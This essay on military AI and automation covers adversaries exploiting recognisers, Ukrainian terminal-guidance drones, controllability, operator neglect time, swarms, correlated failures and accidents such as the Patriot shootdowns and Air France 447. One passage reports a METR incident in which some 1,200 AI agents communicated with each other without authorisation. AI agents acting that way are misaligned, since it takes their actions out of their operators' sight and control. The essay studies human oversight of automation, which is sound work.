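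Roy Lindelauf and Herwin Meerveld, who work on data science for the Dutch defence ministry, explain in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (2025) that some planning software methods assume a small change in the input leads to a small, predictable change in the outcome. In war, the outcome can change abruptly. For example, a route slightly closer to an enemy position may be much more dangerous if it comes within range of a gun.

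Lindelauf and Meerveld add that explanations of an object detector's behavior also often get worse under distribution shift. They offer this as expert judgment, without measurements. If they are right, an operator in unfamiliar conditions has a less reliable machine and less reliable explanations of its choices.

### An opponent who adapts

An enemy, unlike the weather, reacts to the machines it faces, and this changes how an operator should interpret a failure rate. Suppose a recogniser works in 99 out of 100 equally common conditions and always fails in the other one. If the conditions occur at random, the recogniser fails 1% of the time. If an enemy discovers the bad condition and can create it at will, the recogniser fails 100% of the time. If the enemy can create it on only half of the occasions, the recogniser fails about 50% of the time.

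More generally, let pᵢ be how often condition i occurs and fᵢ the failure rate in that condition. Then:

- in an environment that ignores the machine, the failure rate is the average, Σ pᵢfᵢ
- against an opponent who can choose freely, it is the largest fᵢ

A clean test record is evidence of a weapon's average performance. A weapon could complete 3,000 realistic trials without a failure and still have a weakness that didn't come up in them and that an enemy can exploit every time. The largest fᵢ is a worst case, though, because real opponents need time to find a weakness, and smoke, decoys and jammers cost money and don't always work.

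Opponents can interfere with a machine in several ways. Decoys and camouflage change what its sensors detect, although they also fool people, and CSIS reports that developers design some recognition software to spot disguises that human eyes miss. Jamming blocks signals, such as those a drone uses to find its position. Opponents can also exploit a machine's correct behavior. A driverless supply truck that always stops for obstacles is safe and easy to predict, but anyone who knows this can stop it by blocking its path.

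This last case complicates the idea that operators should want predictable machines. The truck is working exactly as its designers intended. If the designers make it stop less readily, it becomes harder to ambush, but also more dangerous to pedestrians and harder for its own operators to predict.

Engineers can repair a weakness once they know about it, but the opponent then looks for another, much as new fooling images kept turning up after each round of retraining. A weapon's success also gives the enemy a reason to change the conditions in which it succeeded. A weapon's performance record therefore stays useful for less time than a factory robot's.

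Both sides in Ukraine have gone through this repeatedly. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) reports that Russia and Ukraine had trouble using machine learning in frontline drones in 2024 and early 2025. Both instead produced more drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't interrupt. Jamming can also lose its effect in other ways. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that researchers attribute the bombs' improved accuracy in 2026 to upgraded satellite technology. A Ukrainian commander who relied on the previous year's results would have overestimated the protection jamming offered.

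### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Jamming is also the main reason for the spread of *terminal guidance*, the best-documented use of AI in Ukrainian attack drones. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by live video from its camera, but the video or the control signal often fails near the target. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and software tracks it and steers the drone for the last part of the flight, even if the radio link fails.

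Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that small FPV drones were the first to get this technology on a large scale, in 2025. Fixed-wing drones that attack supply routes up to about 150 miles behind the front followed in 2026. The reported results are impressive, but they come from different kinds of sources and cover different conditions:

| Result | Where it comes from | What it covers |
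|---|---|---|
| Hit rate rose from 20% to 80% | Preliminary data from one brigade | One company's guidance module |
| Hit rate rose from 10–20% to 70–80% | CSIS interviews with soldiers and manufacturers | FPV drones at the front |
| Six of seven manufacturers passed | State trial | Attacks on a moving vehicle under set conditions |

The first figure is for a roughly $70 module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports the result and describes the module as better at tracking targets through shadows and tree cover. One brigade's early results can't show how the module performs with less experienced pilots or on another part of the front.

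The second figure is more independent, because CSIS does not sell drones and conducted dozens of interviews. But some of those interviews were with manufacturers, and the comparison was not controlled, so the units that received the new modules may also have had better drones or easier targets. CSIS adds that units now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This fits the hit rates, since a drone that hits 10–20% of the time needs five to ten attempts on average, while one that hits 70–80% needs fewer than two. However, the hit rates and the drone counts may come from the same people, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

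The state trial is the only one of the three with published rules. Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme that supports defence technology, ran it with the defence ministry in 2026. According to РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026), a Russian-language report by the news agency RBC-Ukraine, each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* adds that the target was a lightly armoured vehicle.

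A drone can pass this trial without a very high hit rate. If it hits with probability p and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least two hits in three attempts is 3p² − 2p³. A drone that hits half the time therefore passes half the time, and one that hits 80% of the time passes about 90% of the time. If all seven manufacturers' drones hit only half the time, the chance of six or more passing would be about 6%. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that the drones hit more than half the time on average, but it can't establish an 80% hit rate for any one of them.

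The published conditions also omit much of what is found on the front line. They cover one type of target at one distance, with no mention of smoke, camouflage, decoys or civilians. The ministry's claim that AI-guided strikes increased tenfold during the year concerns the number of strikes, not their accuracy.

A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanised Brigade, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms*, called the technology "raw" and said it struggled with vehicles moving over uneven ground. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle but turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Both reports are older than the 2026 trial, and one failure is weak evidence of how often a drone fails. But they identify conditions that an average hit rate can hide, such as rough ground and nearby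 objects that look like the target.

These systems do well in what looks like one of the most complex environments in the world mainly because they face only a small part of it. A person has already found the target and decided to attack it, so the software only has to follow one object for a short time. Terminal guidance also removes the drone's dependence on a radio link near the target, which was a major cause of failure. A hit means only that the drone struck the object the pilot had marked, so the higher hit rates don't show that the software can tell a military truck from a civilian one.

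Drone software is starting to take on more of the search for targets. CSIS found no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that finds, selects and attacks targets entirely by itself. But an expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, where the drone then searches for a target. This exposes the software to everything else in the area, including civilians and friendly troops. The same expert says that if a drone flew 200 kilometres by itself, an error on the way could endanger both, which is one reason he expects operators to remain necessary.

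## Correcting a system in time

If a drone makes a mistake 200 kilometres from its base, a person can limit the harm only if they learn of the mistake soon enough and have some way to act. For an operator, controllability is the ability to stop or redirect a system before a failure does unacceptable harm. Engineers use the word differently, and a machine can be fully controllable in their sense even when its operator cannot stop or redirect it.

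### Two meanings of controllability

In control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, a system is controllable if some series of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Take a cart on a straight rail, whose state consists of its position p and its speed v. Every second the cart moves v metres, and then a push u changes its speed:

new p = p + v

new v = v + u

Suppose the cart is at rest at position 0, and we want it to be 5 metres along the rail and moving at 2 metres per second. A push of 5 gives it a speed of 5 metres per second. One second later it is at 5 metres, and a push of −3 cuts its speed to 2 metres per second. Two pushes chosen this way can bring the cart to any position and speed, so it is controllable.

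If two identical carts start side by side on parallel rails and receive the same pushes, they will always stay level, so no series of pushes can take one to 5 metres and the other to 10. The pair is therefore not controllable, even though each cart is controllable on its own. Someone who can send only one common order to a group of identical drones has a similar problem, unless the drones respond to differences in what they sense.

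The mathematical definition of controllability requires only that inputs exist that would steer the system to any desired state. An operator also has to know what state the machine is in, find the right inputs and get them to the machine in time. The Harpy's onboard computer can steer it onto any radar it finds, but the people who launched it may have no way to call it back. Conversely, an officer who can't steer a missile but can order it to self-destruct may still be able to prevent a disaster.

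### Damage potential

According to Scharre, a weapon's damage potential (the harm it could do before someone stops it) depends on how hazardous its task is, how long it takes before someone corrects it, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs has far more damage potential than a small drone with a pistol, even if neither has a human in the loop.

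The delay in correcting a system includes the time a signal takes to travel and the time the operator takes to notice a problem and work out what to do. A steering wheel is little help to the passenger of a self-driving car in dense motorway traffic, especially one who isn't paying attention. Scharre calls the wheel "merely the illusion of control" in this case. The same wheel is a safeguard in a slow car with an attentive supervisor. Even then, the supervisor may not realise that the car is failing until it has hit something, so supervision often limits the harm without preventing the first accident.

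Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars. Two exist, the HARM and the Harpy. The other two were hypothetical when he wrote in 2016: a drone that asks a person before each attack, and one that doesn't. All four could use the same sensor and the same targeting software. Suppose that this software starts to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars:

| Weapon | Where it can find a wrong target | What happens next |
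|---|---|---|
| HARM | A small area, during the short time its seeker is active | It hits one wrong target at most, and the operator can stop firing more |
| Harpy | A wide area, for more than two and a half hours | It hits one wrong target at most, but others already in the air may be impossible to recall |
| Semi-autonomous drone | A wide area, but a person sees each target before it fires | One missile may go astray, and the person can refuse further attacks |
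| Fully autonomous drone | Possibly thousands of miles, over 8 to 24 hours | It can go on attacking wrong targets until it runs out of missiles |

The Harpy is more likely than the HARM to hit the wrong target because it scans more objects. The fully autonomous drone scans even more and can repeat the mistake.

Scharre imagines the semi-autonomous drone sending its operator an image of the target and its surroundings, which would need only a fairly weak radio link. This would let the operator stop an attack on a hospital. But if a civilian radar looks much like a military one in the image, the operator may approve the attack, and may make the same mistake at the next civilian radar.

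Whether a weapon can return to base also affects how people use it. A Harpy can't return, so commanders can't send it on patrol, and launching one already amounts to a decision to use force. They can send out a reusable drone without having decided to attack anything, which is how Scharre's patrol drone could start a war.

### A rough formula

A simple formula, which is not Scharre's own, combines ammunition, speed and delay:

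wrong engagements = the smaller of (magazine size) and (rate × delay)

Here the rate is the number of attacks per minute, and we assume that every attack after the failure begins is wrong. If a weapon has twenty rounds and fires six times a minute, a 30-second delay allows three wrong attacks. A five-minute delay would allow thirty, but the weapon runs out of rounds after twenty.

This weapon empties its magazine in 3 minutes and 20 seconds, so cutting the delay in correcting it from ten minutes to five prevents no wrong engagements. Cutting the delay from two minutes to one prevents six. An army that can't get the delay below 3 minutes and 20 seconds would do better to load fewer rounds.

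Complexity affects both how fast a system makes mistakes and how long its operator takes to correct them. A weapon can make mistakes only as fast as it encounters things it could mistake for targets, so the same faulty software may fire constantly over a busy port but never over an empty sea. A complicated machine can also take longer to correct because its operator needs more time to understand what has gone wrong. At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators took more than two hours to find a valve that had stuck open.

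An off switch is useful because an operator can use it without understanding the machine, and for many machines it is enough. But switching off a ship's missile defence during an attack leaves the ship exposed, so the crew has to judge whether the strange behaviour is a fault or a correct response to something they haven't noticed. That judgment takes time, and it takes longer if they have lost track of what the machine is doing.

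The formula counts attacks but doesn't measure their consequences. During a crisis, a single wrong engagement may be a catastrophe that no later correction can undo. The formula also leaves out the harm a weapon can do without firing. Scharre credits John Borrie, a researcher at UNIDIR, with comparing an armed machine that ignores commands to a mad guard dog. Everyone has to stay out of its reach, so it unintentionally closes off a large area.

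### How long a machine can go unattended

When one person supervises several machines, the delay depends partly on how often that person attends to each. Crandall and Goodrich, who devised the complexity score for mazes, built a model of how a robot's performance changes when its operator looks away:

p = V(π; t, c, r)

Here p is performance, and π is the interaction scheme, which combines the robot's own abilities with the controls and displays its operator uses. The variable t is the time since the operator turned to the robot or away from it, c is the complexity of the surroundings, and r is the interaction rate, measured as how long the robot goes without attention. V is a random process, so the model gives a range of likely performances for each combination of conditions.

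One part of V describes how performance recovers while the operator is dealing with the robot, and the other describes how it declines afterwards. To keep performance above some minimum, the operator has to return before it falls that far. Neglect time has to allow for the moment a returning operator needs to understand the robot's situation, because performance may keep falling during that moment.

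Crandall and Goodrich ran an experiment with forty volunteers to estimate V for three control schemes. When a volunteer finished with a robot, the computer blocked access to it for a set time of 5 to 30 seconds if the robot took instructions for the next junction, or 10 to 60 seconds if it followed markers on a map. Meanwhile, the volunteer drove a second robot or did two-digit sums. Volunteers with a joystick had little reason to leave a robot, so the computer ended each of their turns after about ten seconds.

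Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give results for a complexity of 0.35, which they describe as typical:

| Scheme | Time to reach peak performance | Performance after 30 seconds alone |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick | A few seconds | Zero |
| Instruction for the next junction | About ten seconds longer | At or near zero |
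| Markers on a map | About ten seconds longer | About 40% of capacity |

The joystick was the quickest way to correct a robot but needed constant attention. *Neglect Tolerant Teaming* (Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson, 2003) describes a similar experiment with 32 students. A joystick robot's performance fell to zero after about half a second, because the robot stopped when the students let go of the stick to use the mouse.

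At a complexity of 0.2, robots that took instructions for the next junction performed better than those that followed markers, although they needed more of the operator's time. As complexity increased, the junction scheme deteriorated the fastest of the three schemes. One likely reason is that clutter could turn a robot round without the robot detecting it, and it would then drive in the wrong direction until someone checked on it.

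Goodrich and colleagues suggest defining complexity as whatever features of the surroundings make performance decline. That definition guarantees a decline, so the fall in performance is less informative than it seems. How much the schemes differ is a real finding, and so is the observation that performance became more variable in complex worlds, although they give no figures. An operator in a complex world has to expect worse results on average and is also less sure what to expect from a particular run.

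Real robots behaved somewhat differently from simulated ones. Crandall and colleagues had eight students drive one through a condemned building full of boxes, with the computer game Tetris as a distraction. The robot still coped better with neglect when it followed markers, but its peak performance was lower than with junction instructions. It couldn't determine its own position precisely, so it sometimes headed for the wrong spot. Neglect times measured in a simulator may therefore overestimate how long a real robot can be left unattended.

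### How many robots one person can manage

Interaction time is how long an operator needs, on average, to bring a robot back to its best performance. Suppose that each robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. While the first robot works alone, the operator has time for four others, so one person can manage five. With a sixth robot, the operator would get back to the first one 15 seconds late. In general:

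number of robots = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The result of the division is rounded down, since nobody can manage a third of a robot. Researchers call this number *fan-out*.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive the same formula from the share of the operator's time that each robot needs. In this example, each robot needs 15 seconds out of every 75, or 20%, so five robots use all of the operator's time. This version also works when robots need different amounts of time. Two robots that need 20% each and one that needs 50% leave the operator with 10% free, so adding another robot that needs 50% would exceed the time available.

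Olsen and Goodrich also explain why complex surroundings shorten neglect time. They imagine a robot that drives in a straight line until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. A larger forest is no harder for this robot if the trees are equally far apart, but a denser forest is. If the robot moves at one metre per second and needs a clear path one metre wide, it covers one square metre of ground every second. With trees scattered at random, one to every 60 square metres, it will run for an average of 60 seconds before it stops. Taking this average as the neglect time gives:

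| Ground per tree | Average time before the robot stops | Robots per operator (15 seconds of attention each) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m² | 60 seconds | 5 |
| 30 m² | 30 seconds | 3 |
| 15 m² | 15 seconds | 2 |
| 7.5 m² | 7.5 seconds | 1 |

The real decline is probably steeper, because Goodrich and colleagues found that complex worlds also made interactions less efficient. If the neglect time falls to 30 seconds and denser trees also raise the interaction time from 15 to 20 seconds, the operator can manage only two robots instead of three.

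Designers can lengthen the neglect time by making the robot more capable, for instance by letting it steer around a tree, or by slowing it down. Halving the robot's speed doubles the time it takes to reach the next tree, but also doubles its total travel time.

The formula gives an upper limit. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs help, remembering what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. Choosing a robot takes longer when there are more of them, so interaction time should grow with the size of the team. They also found that placing a robot at random and timing how long it kept going overestimated neglect time. In practice, people stepped in early when they saw a dead end ahead, and gave short, cautious orders because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones.

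Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, tested whether measurements of this kind can predict how a whole team performs. Thirteen people first guided robots to goals in partly unexplored mazes, using either junction instructions or a scheme in which the robot planned its own route to a marker. The researchers used these results to predict how long teams of three robots would take to collect nine goals, then had 23 other people carry out that task with three robots.

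The model's predictions were good except in the most complex mazes with the most demanding robots, where people did much better than predicted. In the model, each robot had its own task. But in the mazes any robot could collect any goal, so people spread the robots out, waited for a goal to appear near one of them and ignored the rest. This is encouraging because it shows operators finding sensible ways to cope with more machines than they can manage.

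The method worked because most of the robots in these experiments stood still or wandered when nobody attended to them, which wasted time but did no harm. An ignored weapon might attack someone, so average neglect time is the wrong basis for deciding how many weapons one person should supervise. Crandall and colleagues mention a stricter standard for future work, such as 90% confidence that the robot won't fail.

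In the forest with one tree per 60 square metres, the chance that the robot meets no tree for t seconds is e^(−t/60). The robot travels for 60 seconds on average before meeting a tree, but its chance of having met none falls to 90% after 6.3 seconds. An operator who needs 15 seconds per robot could manage five robots based on the average time, but only one based on the 90% threshold.

### Swarms

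Some groups are too large for anyone to manage one machine at a time. An operator who spent 15 seconds on each machine in a group of 200 would need 50 minutes to attend to every machine once. Designers of *swarms* therefore give each machine simple rules for responding to its neighbours, and these responses together produce the group's behaviour.

A swarm can behave in ways that nobody programmed into any of its members. Army ants follow the scent of the ants ahead of them, which normally keeps a column together. If some lose the main trail, they may follow each other in a circle until they die of exhaustion, even though no ant has a rule for walking in circles. Scharre likens robot swarms to ants, termites and bees, and notes that groups of simple machines can behave in surprising ways, just as a single sophisticated machine can.

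A made-up example shows how this could go wrong with weapons. Suppose that when one drone in a very large swarm fires, nine others chosen at random receive its signal, and each has a 10% chance of firing too. One false alarm then sets off 0.9 more drones on average, those set off 0.81 more, and so on, for an average total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or ten drones. If the swarm flies closer together and twelve drones receive each signal, each drone that fires sets off 1.2 others on average. Most false alarms would still die out, but about one in three would spread until roughly a third of the swarm had fired.

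Real drones would mostly signal to the same few neighbours, so false alarms would spread less easily than this. But the spacing alone determines whether a false alarm reaches a handful of drones or a third of the swarm. Each drone follows the same rule in both cases, and a test of one drone, or of ten, would not reveal the danger.

People can steer swarms by commanding groups of robots. In experiments with simulated swarms of 50 to 200 robots that searched for targets, volunteers either selected groups and gave them orders or placed beacons that influenced any robots nearby. Swarms without human help did better in open surroundings, but swarms whose operators selected groups did best in complex surroundings. Complexity therefore makes operators' help more valuable, even though it reduces the number of machines they can look after.

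These results are about steering a swarm as a whole, which an operator can do without knowing where each robot will go. That level of control may be enough for a swarm that searches a building, but not for an armed one.

Corrections may also take longer to reach a swarm. If robots can communicate only with their neighbours, an order has to pass from one to the next. If each step takes half a second, an order to stop would take about 25 seconds to travel along a line of fifty robots, and the last robots would keep following the old order until then. In the formula for wrong engagements, that adds 25 seconds to the delay.

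### Identical systems with the same flaw

Machines that don't communicate can still fail together, because copies of the same software contain the same mistakes. Scharre therefore argues that armies should consider the total damage that all the weapons of one type in use at a time could do. If fifty of the twenty-round weapons fail at once, a 30-second delay allows 150 wrong engagements, and a five-minute delay allows 1,000.

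He contrasts this with human error. People in the same situation often reach different conclusions, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make precisely the same mistake at the same time. Suppose that an army sends out 100 weapons, and each has a 1% chance of attacking friendly troops. How dangerous this is depends on whether the failures are independent or come from one flaw that affects all the weapons at once:

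| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of weapons that fail | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that at least ten fail | Less than one in a million | 1% |

The average failure rate is the same in both cases, and exercises may not reveal the difference either. If failures are independent, the army would almost certainly see one within the first few exercises, but if the weapons share a flaw, it has a 60% chance of completing fifty exercises without a failure and could go to war believing that the weapons are safe.

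Scharre slightly overstates the contrast between people and machines. Soldiers with the same training and the same wrong map can also make the same mistake, and weapons that keep learning in service may diverge. Shared software also has the advantage that one repair fixes every copy. Still, orders based on a wrong map usually reach soldiers who can notice that something is odd and stop, while a hundred copies of one program are unlikely to include one that does.

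An army can benefit from the similarity between copies of a system if they don't all meet a new condition at the same moment, because one copy's failure can reveal a flaw in the others. If one F-22 had crossed the date line a day before the rest, its failure would have warned the other pilots. But an enemy who discovers the flaw will try to trigger it in as many weapons as possible at once.

### Machines that react to machines

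Different systems can also trigger each other's actions. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares was at one point down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day. Much of the fall took only a few minutes, and prices had mostly recovered within half an hour.

According to the joint report of the two American market regulators, a fund had started a program to sell a large number of share-index futures, contracts whose value rises and falls with the market. The program set its selling rate at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Economists still disagree about how much the fund's program contributed, but in the regulators' account each program did roughly what its designers had told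 it to do.

An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange made the decisive correction by stopping trading in these contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover. Five seconds would hardly have been enough for a person to notice the problem, let alone understand it, but it was long enough to interrupt programs that were reacting to each other many times a second.

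Opposing weapons could get into a similar loop. Two countries might have automated border defences that each respond to the other's activity with activity 10% stronger. If they take turns, with one response each second, the level of activity rises tenfold in about 24 seconds. Each system would look restrained in its own country's tests, and neither country could test the two together because the other side keeps its software secret. There is also no equivalent of a stock exchange with the power to halt both systems.

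Machines on the same side can surprise their operators too. In August 2026 METR described an incident in which some 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) communicated with each other without authorisation. In a group of that size, about 719,000 pairs could exchange messages. Testing agents one at a time reveals nothing about what passes between them. If an operator shuts down one misbehaving agent, the others keep running, and some may already have received its messages.

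## What human operators understand of complex automation

Operators must notice that a machine is misbehaving before they can stop it. They do this by comparing its behavior with what they expect from their *mental model*, a simplified picture of how it works. A pilot's mental model of an autopilot might be "it holds the height I set", which leaves out most of the program but is enough for almost every flight.

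A mental model can be wrong and still be useful. Many people treat a thermostat like a tap and set it well above the temperature they want, hoping to warm the house faster. A simple on-off boiler heats the house at the same speed whatever the setting, so the mistake does little harm if they remember to turn the dial back. But some heat pumps switch on an electric heater that is expensive to run when the setting is several degrees above the room temperature. Someone who switches from a boiler to one of these heat pumps and keeps the old habit may get a much higher bill. The heat pump has a state that the owner's mental model omits and the dial doesn't show.

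Complex machines have more hidden states than simple ones. Operators learn mostly from the states a machine is usually in, so their mental models tend to omit the states in which rare failures occur.

Operators also need to know what the machine is currently doing. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge notes that people who ran industrial plants by hand might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over from a computer in an emergency doesn't have time to do this.

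### Ironies of automation

In Bainbridge's account, the designer may regard people as unreliable and automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. These are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argues that automation makes people worse at both.

Taking over manually requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions. Someone out of practice overshoots, so the process swings back and forth around the target, and the operator can't easily tell whether the original fault or their own corrections are causing the swings. Yet operators usually take over because something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her time depended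 on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. An alarm can reduce the need for constant attention, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines crew tried to take off from Detroit without extending the flaps, and the system that should have warned them did not work. The crash killed all but one of the people on board. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives it as an example of a crew relying on automation that had failed.

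Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In 1985 one engine of a China Airlines 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot countered the resulting roll while the captain concentrated on the falling airspeed. When he switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled over and dropped about 30,000 feet before he recovered it. Bainbridge advises that automatic systems should "fail obviously". If an operator discovers a fault only when the automation can no longer compensate for it, there is little time left to understand the problem.

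Bainbridge's most serious objection is that engineers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then ask a person to check those decisions. She calls this "an impossible task". If the computer considers more factors and works faster, the person can't verify each step in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgment wasn't good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to judge the result.

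She slightly overstates this point. A person may be worse than the computer at the routine decision but still have information the computer lacks, such as that a friendly aircraft is due to land nearby. Checking is impossible only when the supervisor has no such information and no better way of judging.

Bainbridge would still automate a plant's shutdown if it is cheap and simple. If operators have a few minutes to react, practice on a realistic simulator can teach them responses that give them more time. For failures that develop within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable, she thinks nobody should build the plant. She also suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

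### Experiments on losing awareness

*Ironies of Automation* reviews other people's research and doesn't measure how large these effects are. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of its argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Volunteers did a navigation task with the help of an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists), which then failed. The researchers varied how much control the volunteers had and measured their *situation awareness*, meaning how well they perceived and understood what was going on and could predict what would come next.

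Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had while the program was working. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they had gone from working out the answers to passively receiving them. If they are right, a person can watch the right screen constantly and still lose track of the situation.

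Kaber and Endsley then looked for a division of labour that would keep people involved. They divided control into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Assigning each function to the person, the computer or both gave them ten levels of automation, including these:

| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
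| Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Thirty students played a simple game at these levels. Coloured boxes of different sizes moved towards the centre of a screen, and the students had to eliminate them before they reached it. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. Each student had four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times and the student had to take over for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the game at random moments and asked what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next.

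Students dealt with considerably more boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out than under manual control. When the computer also helped to generate options, they dealt with fewer boxes than when they planned alone. Kaber and Endsley suspected that the planning overloaded them. Whether the person or the computer selected the option made no significant difference. The students let the most boxes through under manual control, so keeping people fully involved can worsen performance.

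The study is useful mainly because it separates kinds of help that people tend to group together as "automation". We can probably learn little from it about fading skills, because a ten-minute game can't show what happens after a night of watching a radar screen or ten years of letting the autopilot fly.

Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, calls the general problem the "automation conundrum". The more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its operators are to have the awareness they need to take over. More reliable automation can still be safer overall. Suppose one autopilot hands control to its pilot once in 100 flights, and the pilot mishandles 1% of those takeovers. A better autopilot does so once in 10,000 flights, but its pilot is out of practice and mishandles 20%. The first aircraft has a mishandled takeover once in 10,000 flights and the second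 once in 50,000, so the second is safer even though its pilot is much worse at taking over.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. Its computer tracks objects by radar and classifies them, and its crew can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

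The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the crew of an American battery saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. Believing they were under attack, they fired and killed both men in the Tornado.

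Several separate problems had combined to produce that picture:

- The computer identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight path, and engineers had set the criteria broadly enough to cover the many types that exist worldwide. A Tornado coming in to land could match them.
- The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had probably failed, and its crew seem not to have known.
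- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second method of identifying friendly aircraft.
- Much of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew had a poor view of what else was in the air.

The crew could see the computer's classification and the missing reply, but not the reasons for either. Their training had covered generic threats, with little on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's path changed.

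On 24 March the pilot of an American F-16 fired a HARM anti-radar missile at a Patriot battery's radar because he thought it was hostile and had locked on to him. Nobody was hurt, but the incident shows that other people in the area also had to guess what the system was doing. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

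The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later reviewed Patriot's performance and found that its operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attacks the designers had in mind, but the crews faced very few Iraqi missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and 60 Patriot units. It estimated that the units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could kill someone.

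To judge how likely an alarm is to be false, a Patriot crew needs to know how common the real threat is as well as how accurate the computer is. If the computer mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million observations, three million observations would produce three false alarms. Patriot units engaged nine real ballistic missiles during the war, so three of the twelve alarms would be false, even though the computer was right about friendly aircraft 99.9999% of the time. If Iraq never fired any anti-radiation missiles, every alarm for one was false.

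Complexity explains part of the Tornado's loss. A dead transponder, missing codes and a missing communications link are minor problems separately, and the crew had no way of working out in a minute how they combined. However, the rule that misclassified the aircraft wasn't very complicated. Someone could have told the crew that it was broad and that a landing aircraft might match it. Better communications might have prevented the launch even if the software had been no simpler. Training and organisation therefore seem to explain more of this accident than the computer's complexity.

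### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators reconstructed the flight from its recorders, which search teams recovered from the seabed two years later:

1. While the captain was resting, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers could no longer trust the readings, so the autopilot and automatic thrust switched off. The flight controls also changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.
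2. One of the two co-pilots took the controls and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to nearly 38,000 and lost speed.
3. Within a minute, a stall warning began to sound and continued for 54 seconds. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot mostly kept it up.
4. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot had switched off. Around this time the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the readings of the wing's angle to the air, and the stall warning stopped.
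5. When the co-pilot lowered the nose a little, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.
6. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had switched off.

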